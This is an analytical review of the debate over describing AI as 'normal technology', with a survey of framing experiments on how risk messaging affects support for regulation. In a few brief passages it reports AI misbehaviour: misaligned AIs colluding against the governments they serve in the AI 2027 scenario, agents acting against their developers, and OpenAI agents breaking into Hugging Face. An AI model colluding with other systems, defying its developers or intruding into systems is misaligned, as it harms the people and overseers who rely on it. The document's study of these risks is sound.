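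The objection also weakens the advice to give defenders better AI. The AI Futures Project argues that there is no defence if the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned. In the worst branch of its AI 2027 scenario, the United States and China rely on misaligned AIs to protect them from each other, and the two AIs make a deal. The Project grants that defence might be possible if only some systems were misaligned. But defenders would then need a model they could trust, which alignment research is meant to provide.

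The Project also doubts that spreading AI widely would help a government respond to surprises. It asks whether officials could tighten sanctions on a terrorist group more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The banks are easier to direct. But Narayanan and Kapoor argued for spreading AI mainly because of a different danger, that a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone at once. A system with a few large banks has the same weakness.

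Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if their view is wrong, it will probably be entirely wrong, because its parts depend on one another. A government that accepts their view therefore has a good reason to pay for some safeguards that would still work if the view turned out to be wrong.

### Whether a risk can be "speculative"

The 2025 essay's category of speculative risk depends on a distinction between epistemic and stochastic uncertainty. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is an asteroid with an estimated 2% chance of collision. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the true probability was 0% or 100%, and the 2% reflected only the limits of astronomers' measurements. Stochastic uncertainty is about events that nothing has settled yet. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10% is mostly describing this kind, because the risk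 depends on future crises and how leaders will respond to them. The essay groups catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid because the argument for it rests on assumptions about AI systems that research might show to be false.

The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent because someone with perfect foreknowledge would put nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. Everyone else has to argue about how often such wars happen and how far present conditions differ from the past, and they don't reach agreement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The outcome could also depend on existing facts that forecasters don't know, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon. The Project adds that the essay's own concerns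 fail its test, since nobody knows whether AI will weaken or strengthen social trust, yet the essay treats the loss of trust as a risk worth worrying about.

These examples show that the distinction is not sharp, but a weaker version of it holds. Nuclear weapons exist, a state has used them, and hardly anyone thinks the risk of another nuclear attack is zero. But some informed people think the risk of a misaligned AI taking control is zero. The two risks therefore differ in how well they are understood, and the Project accepts that the AI risk is harder to assess.

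The asteroid example counts against governments waiting, because it was an unusually convenient case. Astronomers knew which measurements would show whether the asteroid would hit Earth, and they had the answer years before the possible impact. Nobody knows which experiment would show whether advanced AI will turn against its developers, and conclusive evidence might come only from the disaster itself.

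Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that they never told governments to ignore speculative risks. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is inferring this recommendation and that the essay never makes it explicitly. Narayanan and Kapoor do reject multiplying the harm of an AI catastrophe by its probability and comparing the result with the cost of prevention. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. The Project replies that being unable to calculate a risk is no reason to act as if it were zero.

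The AI Futures Project's main example is the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" saw how fast it was spreading and extrapolated. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why, because most things usually change slowly. Cowen noted that research on forecasting often favours the base-raters, but he leaned towards the growthers without being sure. The AI Futures Project argues that people who called a pandemic too speculative to prepare for were waiting for a certainty that might come too late, and that classing AI risks as speculative repeats the mistake.

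Covid is a convenient example, because many scares come to nothing. The Project acknowledges this problem, mentioning the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and answers that it only wants governments to weigh the evidence they have. The growthers also had better evidence than anyone has about AI catastrophe, because they could count infections with the virus they feared. Measurements of what AI can do are only indirect evidence of the harm it might cause.

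The Covid comparison still works against anyone who demands proof before doing anything, but it gives less guidance on what to do. In early March 2020, a government could have ordered masks and tests at little cost, even if the people predicting rapid growth in cases had turned out to be wrong. Closing every school would have done far more harm if they were wrong. The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" policies resemble the masks, so the comparison is a strong argument for funding them quickly but a much weaker one for licensing AI models.

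### Preparing for a danger decades away

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to plan for what comes after the advanced but controllable AI they describe. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to think about preparing for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They give no dates, but the AI Futures Project guesses from the comparison that they have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind. The AI Futures Project expects AI to transform the world much sooner, but argues that governments should start preparing even if that forecast is wrong.

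The Project gives four examples of problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled: the American federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, the shortage of housing in large cities, and climate change, which more nuclear power would have eased. It accepts that distant dangers are harder to foresee and that governments should discount the benefits of preventing them, but not entirely. If the crisis is decades away, it will fall on today's children, and the Project says leaving them unprepared would be a betrayal.

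In most of these cases, people understood the problem when they put it off. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that misuse of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and anyone can work out how a debt grows. The examples show the harm in postponing a known remedy. There is no agreed remedy for a superintelligence that may be 50 years away, so much of the money spent on one now could be wasted. Training specialists and building agencies that can adapt would still be useful.

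In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Lazar defends anticipating AI's effects only within a technological horizon, the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. Some AI agents already act against their developers' wishes, and governments taking this approach could prepare for them without first agreeing on a theory of superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system that would detect when agents become capable of transforming particular fields. This would help only if the warning came well before the harm. They describe the leaderboard as a way to measure the present, so someone else would have to decide what to do when it raised an alarm.

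The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies, since both sides want transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. They disagree when protecting against one danger makes another worse. In such cases, the Project says, Narayanan and Kapoor would err on the side of worrying less about human extinction. The Project wants officials to give heavy weight to the possibility that AI will be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

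### An ordinary economy with extraordinary dangers

A person can accept almost everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about the economy and still think their description is dangerous. Thompson called their essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen on AI, and found that it fitted much of the evidence in May 2026. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and jobs and pay for radiologists were still rising. But he also pointed out that a normal technology can be very harmful. American meatpacking and coal mining, for example, were chaotic and unsafe before regulation caught up.

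Thompson thinks AI departs from this pattern because it is dangerous, including in ways that even its developers do not foresee. In April, Thompson (2026) had written that the industry's mood turned from speed to caution after Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model, which was very good at hacking, was too dangerous to release to the general public. He could understand a plan to treat AI as normal and let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or one to treat it as abnormal and stop companies from selling products that were too dangerous.

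The objection matters for policy because economic evidence is a large part of what makes the description persuasive. An official may look at the unemployment figures and conclude that AI is normal, even though those figures don't measure whether a new model could help someone shut down a hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, including that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They had already written in their 2025 guide that a reader could coherently accept their argument about the economy and reject the one about safety. They also expect AI to surprise people. Most observers did not foresee "AI psychosis" (delusions that chatbots seem to encourage), and the election manipulation that many had predicted had not happened by September 2025.

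Thompson treats unforeseen dangers as a reason to keep some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should instead avoid "the false comfort of prediction" and become better at responding. Nobody can test for a danger that nobody has imagined, but relying on response works only if society can still respond after the first surprise, which is more likely with delusions and computer worms than with an engineered epidemic.

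The reply to Thompson also shows a practical weakness in resilience, the alternative Narayanan and Kapoor favor. Resilience requires legislators to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to get warnings to schools, hospitals and small businesses. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up, the American federal government is bad at this kind of work because it has spent decades adding procedures and giving more people the power to block decisions. Restricting AI companies is easier because a president can do it alone, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act. It is also morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor had yet to see concrete federal action.

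Proponents of the ordinary-technology description conclude that governments must get better at normal policymaking. This is sensible advice, but it will take years to follow, and it leaves open what a government should do in the meantime. If the description leads officials to give up a restriction they could impose this year in favour of several programmes they can't yet run, the public may get neither the restriction nor the programmes.

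Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a single breakthrough making models much cheaper to train could defeat a nonproliferation restriction overnight. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden. A country with weak defences could still use the restriction to gain time to strengthen them.

### What people hear in the word "normal"

The word "normal" could do harm even if everything in "AI as Normal Technology" is right. Readers may find it reassuring, as a patient does when a doctor calls a test result normal, but Narayanan and Kapoor mean almost the opposite. They use cars and social media as examples of powerful technologies with unpredictable effects on society, and say AI's unpredictability makes it a more serious challenge for policymakers. They also describe their expectations about AI and jobs as more aggressive than those of most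 economists who study the subject.

Some people took the phrase differently from how Narayanan and Kapoor meant it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users were disappointed. The writer Max Read summed up the reaction as "A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)", which Karpf quoted with approval in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay at the same time and called it strange, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They expect effects on society to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly. People who decide that AI is normal because one model disappointed them may be badly prepared for the next model.

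Officials or lobbyists who have cited the essay to oppose a rule are harder to find. The general argument that AI resembles earlier technologies and so needs few new rules is common, and some versions are older than the essay. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), published three months before the essay, argued that governments have long regulated how people use computers and not how companies build them. Perault wrote it for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used the same kind of argument in a July 2026 podcast (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). In the podcast, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, drew on the history of technology to argue that governments were rushing to regulate something they did not yet understand.

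Politicians and advocacy groups have made similar comparisons. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Ted Cruz wanted to copy the light-touch approach that President Clinton and Congress took to the internet in the 1990s. The policy analyst Adam Thierer made the same comparison in testimony to Congress in September 2025, saying that America would not have led the world in digital technology if it had had "50 state computer bureaus", according to Digital Liberty's *Choosing America Over California in AI*. In its *TPA Comments on AI Action Plan*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance complained that too many people treat AI as categorically different from what came before and so abandon proven principles of regulation.

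The reasoning closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's comes from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). In comments to the White House science office, ICLE started from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology with a very uncertain future. It concluded that the government should apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and gather evidence before writing new ones, because regulation can impose irreversible costs. Narayanan and Kapoor share the premise but want governments to spend money and prepare now. A legislator who accepts that AI is an ordinary technology therefore still has to choose between preparing and waiting. ICLE's argument about irreversible costs also applies to irreversible harm from AI, which is a reason not to wait.

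At least one company has clearly borrowed an academic idea, though not "normal technology", to argue for fewer rules. In December 2024, a16z urged the United States to regulate only AI's "marginal risk", a concept it credited to leading academics. It used the term to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. An investor could use "normal technology" in the same way, and a Princeton professor's name would make the argument look less self-interested.

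But people can oppose regulation without calling AI "normal". Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that people remained firmly in control of the technology and that fears of its malevolence were misguided. That view is close to the ordinary-technology description. By June 2026 he was opposing "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, arguing that America was only six to nine months ahead of China. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said that "every month counts". This argument is strongest if AI is so powerful that a few months' lead matters a great deal.

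Other American leaders have combined dramatic language with a preference for light rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called AI a "magical technology" in New India Abroad's *AI must be demystified, says White House official*. He later pressed the G20 group of large economies for lighter regulation, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. In a September 2026 speech that Sinha quotes, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Dropping the word "normal" would barely weaken these leaders' case against regulation.

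The description can have a more direct influence when someone uses it openly as a premise. The think tank Brookings published an article arguing that if superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen export controls on advanced chips. The administration had decided in December 2025 to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a highly capable chip but not the company's best. Readers of the article can see that its conclusion depends on a forecast, which isn't clear from the word "normal" alone, and can ask what harm the sales would do if the forecast were wrong.

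### Whether "normal" makes adoption seem settled

Critics who do not expect superintelligence have a different complaint. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education given on 23 November 2026, Watters (2026) objected that the word "normal" makes AI look like the next step in inevitable progress. She noted that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*, and asked what had changed. She does not think AI now works as advertised, and suggested that people may have got used to the deception. She agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that those who predict an AI apocalypse exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she thinks calling AI normal also suggests that people have no choice.

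Watters drew on *Forces of Production*, in which the historian David Noble examined how corporate and military interests shaped automation in American industry after the Second World War. Noble argued that engineers were wrongly presented as neutral agents of progress, and that this protected their work from political scrutiny. If the same is true of AI, a public that regards its spread as normal is less likely to ask who chose it and who gains. This affects safety because declining to use a technology is one way to avoid its risks, as when a school doesn't give its pupils a chatbot and so doesn't have to monitor what it tells them.

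One of Narayanan and Kapoor's core premises is the rejection of technological determinism, the belief that technology alone decides how society develops. They stress that people and institutions could bring about radically different futures. Their approach can be combined with Watters's concern. In an interview with Farrar (2026) in *Harvard Expert*, Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that he would regulate AI like any other technology and that governments should not passively accept it as inevitable. The sense of inevitability also has sources other than the word "normal". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, blames it on the promise of imminent human-level AI.

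Still, Watters's reading has some basis in what Narayanan and Kapoor have written. Their guide says that AI is not going away and that most people won't be able to ignore it as they can cryptocurrency. Narayanan's slides advise policymakers to "promote diffusion, not innovation", which means encouraging people to use AI. He and Kapoor may have useful, well-tested products in mind, and their earlier book was about AI that doesn't work. But a school board that asked them whether to adopt AI at all would find more advice on how to adopt it well than on whether to adopt it.

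### Whether authors answer for a phrase

Authors can often foresee how other people will use their words, even though they can't control it. "Normal" is an everyday word, and a reader who sees only the title can't know its special meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the misunderstanding within five months, which counts in their favour. But in the same article, they announced that they had renamed their newsletter after the phrase and were expanding the essay into a book. They had decided that the contrast with superintelligence was worth some confusion. That was reasonable, but it makes them partly responsible if officials who read only the title become complacent.

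Narayanan and Kapoor are not responsible for lobbyists who were making the same argument before the essay appeared. Blaming them would be as unfair as blaming the researchers who popularised "superintelligence" for Trump's use of it as the name of a prize to be won. But they can reasonably object in public when someone uses their phrase to oppose measures they support, such as transparency rules. A letter to a committee considering such rules would be more useful than a correction in their newsletter, because it would reach the people about to act on the mistake rather than mostly those who already follow their work.

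## What survey experiments show about describing AI risk

A framing experiment can test whether the word "normal" makes people complacent about AI. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of the same subject, while a control group reads a neutral text or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as how much AI worries them or whether the government should regulate it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and earlier opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts are the likely cause.

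A survey without a control group can't show whether a description of AI risk changes people's opinions. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares opinions before and after an event at Harvard, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably unusual, and answering a question twice can itself change the answer. Careful researchers also preregister their experiments, meaning they publish their hypotheses before collecting data, so that they can't pick out whichever result looks striking afterwards.

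### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Critics of the discontinuity framing often argue that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In one version of this "distraction hypothesis", such talk distracts people by attracting hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, examines this version step by step and finds it weak. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the worry. Even if talk of extinction brought in money, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from those harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

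Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three preregistered experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

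The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. Neither experiment found that the same headlines lowered ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, and in the first those ratings rose slightly. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

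One result does favour the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the text had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Here it was 0.051 after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. When they asked the question again in the third and largest experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

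This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not push present harms out of people's minds. But the participants could rate every danger highly, whereas legislatures have to choose which hearings to hold and foundations have to choose which grants to make. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, likewise says that the Zurich result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The distraction hypothesis is therefore doubtful as a claim about what worries the public, but experiments have barely tested whether it holds for how institutions spend their time and money.

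### What moves people to act

People can be worried about AI and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand rules that reduce AI's risks, including extinction, so they would presumably have been glad to find that warnings of extinction work.

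A survey experiment in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most parts of the population, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes. The jobs result fits polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which found that 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

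This method ranks messages against one another, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages worked. Without a control group, the test can't show whether a warning of extinction makes people more likely to act than no message. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could change a theme's rank. One about a chatbot therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have ranked in the middle. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme may therefore rank first without leading many people to write to Congress.

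Warnings of catastrophe may do badly because they are abstract, not because people refuse to think about catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI in focus groups with conservatives and liberals. The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second round's script described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them. The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

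*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about harm from AI raised participants' concern, and stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories built on statistics. Both camps can also use real incidents, as their responses to the Hugging Face break-in showed. Engagious also found that its participants supported six specific policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates for those policies may therefore not need to settle what kind of technology AI is.

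### Effects on support for regulation

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, another focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the third moved from fear to hope. All three raised support for regulating AI through a federal agency like the FDA. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences in support between the three articles were not statistically significant. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. It also increased the share of people who rated the existential risk as extremely high, from 2% to 9%.

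The student attributed the hopeful article's success partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the experiment randomised which article people read but not how confident they felt afterwards. If it is correct, advocates should describe a workable remedy along with the danger. Describing AI as ordinary technology helps with this because it suggests familiar remedies, such as incident reporting and better defences against cyberattack.

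Bad news about AI seems to strengthen support for regulation more than good news weakens it. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment with mock news articles of roughly 400 words. The article about AI's dangers raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, while the article about its benefits made no significant difference. The article about dangers also made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI applications.

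Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a much narrower subject. They told some of their 2,142 American participants that AI saves energy, told others that it consumes as much electricity as whole countries, and gave a control group no message. On scales from −100 to 100, the message about electricity consumption lowered people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points. The message about saving energy raised the belief by 21 points and lowered support for regulation by 4.

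The paper's abstract presents that 4-point drop as a finding, but the drop was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.069), even though Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test. Such a test counts only changes in the predicted direction, so it is easier to pass. Among people who received the good news from a journalist instead of a scientist, the drop was 6 points and was significant. The experiment gives weak evidence that reassurance reduces support for regulation, and much stronger evidence that people can change their minds a lot about AI while changing them only a little about policy.

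The largest experiment that bears on regulation is about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy. Everyone then said whether they wanted politicians to intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement changed these shares.

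| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The balanced statement increased support for intervention but made people less likely to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on opinion but produced no more signatures. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Campaigners who judge their success by survey responses could therefore badly overestimate how many people will help them.

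"Intervention" is a loose measure of support for safety rules, because it includes policies that promote AI. People who read the balanced statement became more supportive of tax credits for innovation. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups' policy opinions no longer differed. An American election and the collapse of the German government in between may have weakened the effects, but real campaigns also have to compete with other news.

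### Support that is already high

These effects are small partly because most people already want AI regulated. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found broad agreement that AI needs regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 36% of American voters see AI as "a big threat" and another 35% as "concerning", while only 8% find it exciting. Surveys in seven countries for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found broad support for regulation. Support was stronger among people who saw AI as a high risk, but did not depend on whether they were on the left or the right.

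When support is high, a message has fewer people left to persuade. In the three-country experiment, 36% of the control group did not want intervention. The pessimistic statement raised support by 6.7 percentage points, equivalent to nearly a fifth of that group, which is a respectable effect for three paragraphs of text. High support also means a message could dissuade more people, but the optimistic statement lowered support by only 2.6 points.

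But a government can't tell from general support for regulation which regulation to choose. Voters in the Fox News poll split 51% to 49% over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act alone. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group, found that a majority favored measures to make AI's deployment safe over either a ban or no rules at all. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite that result in support of their position, and so could the AI Futures Project. A description of AI is more likely to change opinions on questions that divide people, such as whether to license developers or ban open-weight models, than on whether to regulate at all.

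Poll results also depend on wording, as GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns. In 2025, an Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, while a Pew survey found 50% concerned and 10% excited. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, published in the newsletter secondraven, attributed the gap to respondents having different things in mind when they read "AI". A description of AI could also change what respondents have in mind. Someone who has just read that AI is like electricity may answer the next question thinking of spam filters, while someone who has just read about runaway self-improvement may think of an agent that attacks computers.

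### How small an effect a survey can detect

Many of these studies are too small to find the effects they are looking for. Suppose researchers divide 1,000 people equally among a control group and three messages, so that each group has 250 people, and that 70% of the control group support regulation. Two groups of that size will differ somewhat by luck even if the messages do nothing. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance differences, is

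$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 \times \left(\frac{1}{250} + \frac{1}{250}\right)} \approx 0.041$$

or about 4 percentage points. A difference is significant at the usual level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 8 points. A message that truly changed support by 8 points would pass this test only about half the time, because luck would push the measured difference below the line as often as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the researchers need it to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 11.5 points.

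No statement in the three-country experiment came close to changing the demand for intervention by that much. An experiment would need about 3,700 people in each group, or nearly 15,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change. The Oxford dissertation had about 300 people in each group, so its failure to find a difference between fear and hope doesn't show that they work equally well. Having people answer on a scale can detect somewhat smaller effects, because it also records partial changes of mind.

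A significant result in a small study also tends to exaggerate the true effect. With 250 people in each group, a message whose true effect is 3 points can reach significance only if chance inflates it to about 8 points. Small experiments that report large effects therefore deserve the most suspicion.

### Stand-ins for the ordinary-technology description

No published experiment appears to have asked people to read the ordinary-technology description and then measured their views on AI policy. The closest substitute is a comparison of technical and human-like language. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half the readers got a version in which AI systems "think" and "make decisions". The other half read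 the same content in technical terms, for example that recommendation systems are algorithms companies use to make predictions.

The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured thirteen outcomes, including who people blamed for harm and whether they feared losing control of AI, using a method that can find evidence that an effect is absent. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on twelve outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that pictures of menacing film robots did not change opinions by themselves, but a text presenting AI as a Pandora's box produced less support for AI than one presenting it as social progress.

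This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that the word "normal" alone will mislead the public. But the ordinary-technology description combines plain wording with claims about AI's pace and people's control over it. Hou and colleagues deliberately kept such claims the same in both versions, and they did not ask about support for regulation.

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterward, these readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith that testing could make AI safe. The loss of faith in testing matters for policy because testing before release is among the main things that people worried about catastrophe want governments to require. It also matters given the Oxford finding that people support regulation more when they think it will work. However, Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers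 only with their own earlier ones, and the questions about testing were different before and after, so some of the change may come from the questions.

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, tested several definitions of AI. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the two best definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them less likely to describe it as sentient or conscious. Only 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. A good definition can apparently move some people towards the ordinary-technology view of AI as a tool, but these results don't show whether those people then want more or fewer safety rules.

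Optimistic messages about AI are a poor substitute for Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as normal technology, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do serious harm and want governments to prepare for it. Such messages are more useful for estimating what happens when a reader takes "normal" to mean "harmless". Based on the three-country experiment, that misunderstanding might briefly reduce demand for intervention by two or three points.

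The balanced statement from the same experiment is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean. Participants read that the future was uncertain, that AI could bring both gains and losses, and that the government should promote the technology while protecting workers. Reading it raised demand for intervention by 4 points. This suggests that people can want the government to act without being told that AI is about to transform the world. But the statement was about employment, and its effect on support for rules against engineered viruses or escaped agents could be quite different.

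### What influences officials

Officials may respond differently from the public because they have staff, party loyalties and lobbyists to consider. In the main experiment on officials, conducted in late 2021 before ChatGPT's release, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial-recognition match. Others offered expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank.

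*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports an experiment that sent emails to legislative offices. Stories increased engagement, meaning clicking on a link or registering for a webinar, by 30% over the control emails, and expert information worked equally well. Emails about economic competition did as well as emails about ethics in both parties. Some of the clicks probably came from staff, since the emails went to offices. The experiment shows that different descriptions of AI can get an office's attention, but it doesn't show that any of them changes a vote.

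Surveys show that officials' opinions can change quickly when AI changes. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in each of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Other events that year may have contributed to the rise, but no message in any of the experiments had an effect that large. About 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests that many would be open to whatever description reached them first.

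A description can also affect which party takes up an issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They argue that defining AI as a new problem can keep it out of existing partisan disputes, while presenting it as part of an old problem, such as crime or discrimination, may draw it into them. If so, describing AI as ordinary technology has a disadvantage, because it encourages legislators to treat AI as part of issues they already handle. But Jacobson and colleagues also found that skilled advocates could tie AI to a less contentious issue, such as insurance. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, so much of the argument rests on the case studies.

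### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would need five groups. The control group would read a neutral definition of AI. A second group would read the same definition with one added sentence calling AI a "normal technology". A third would read a fuller account of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, including the harms they expect and the preparations they recommend, and a fourth would read that account without the word "normal". The fifth would read an equally long and calm account of the discontinuity framing. Comparing the third and fourth groups would isolate the effect of the word, and comparing the second and third would show how much the fuller account corrects the impression left by the label alone.

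The researchers should also vary the comparison, so that the result doesn't depend on what people think of electricity. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists fire and the internal combustion engine in the same category as electricity. Before asking about policy, the researchers should ask at least some participants what "normal technology" means, to find out how many take it to mean "safe".

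Asking whether AI needs regulation would reveal little, because most people already say yes. Better questions would name a policy and its drawback, such as licences that delay new models by six months, or a tax to pay for protecting hospitals against cyberattack. Participants could also divide a fixed safety budget between present harms, defences against misuse and research on alignment. This would test the distraction hypothesis more fairly than separate ratings, because people would have to spend less on one danger to spend more on another. Detecting a 3-percentage-point change in support for a policy that 70% favour would require about 18,500 people across the five groups. The researchers should question them again after two months.

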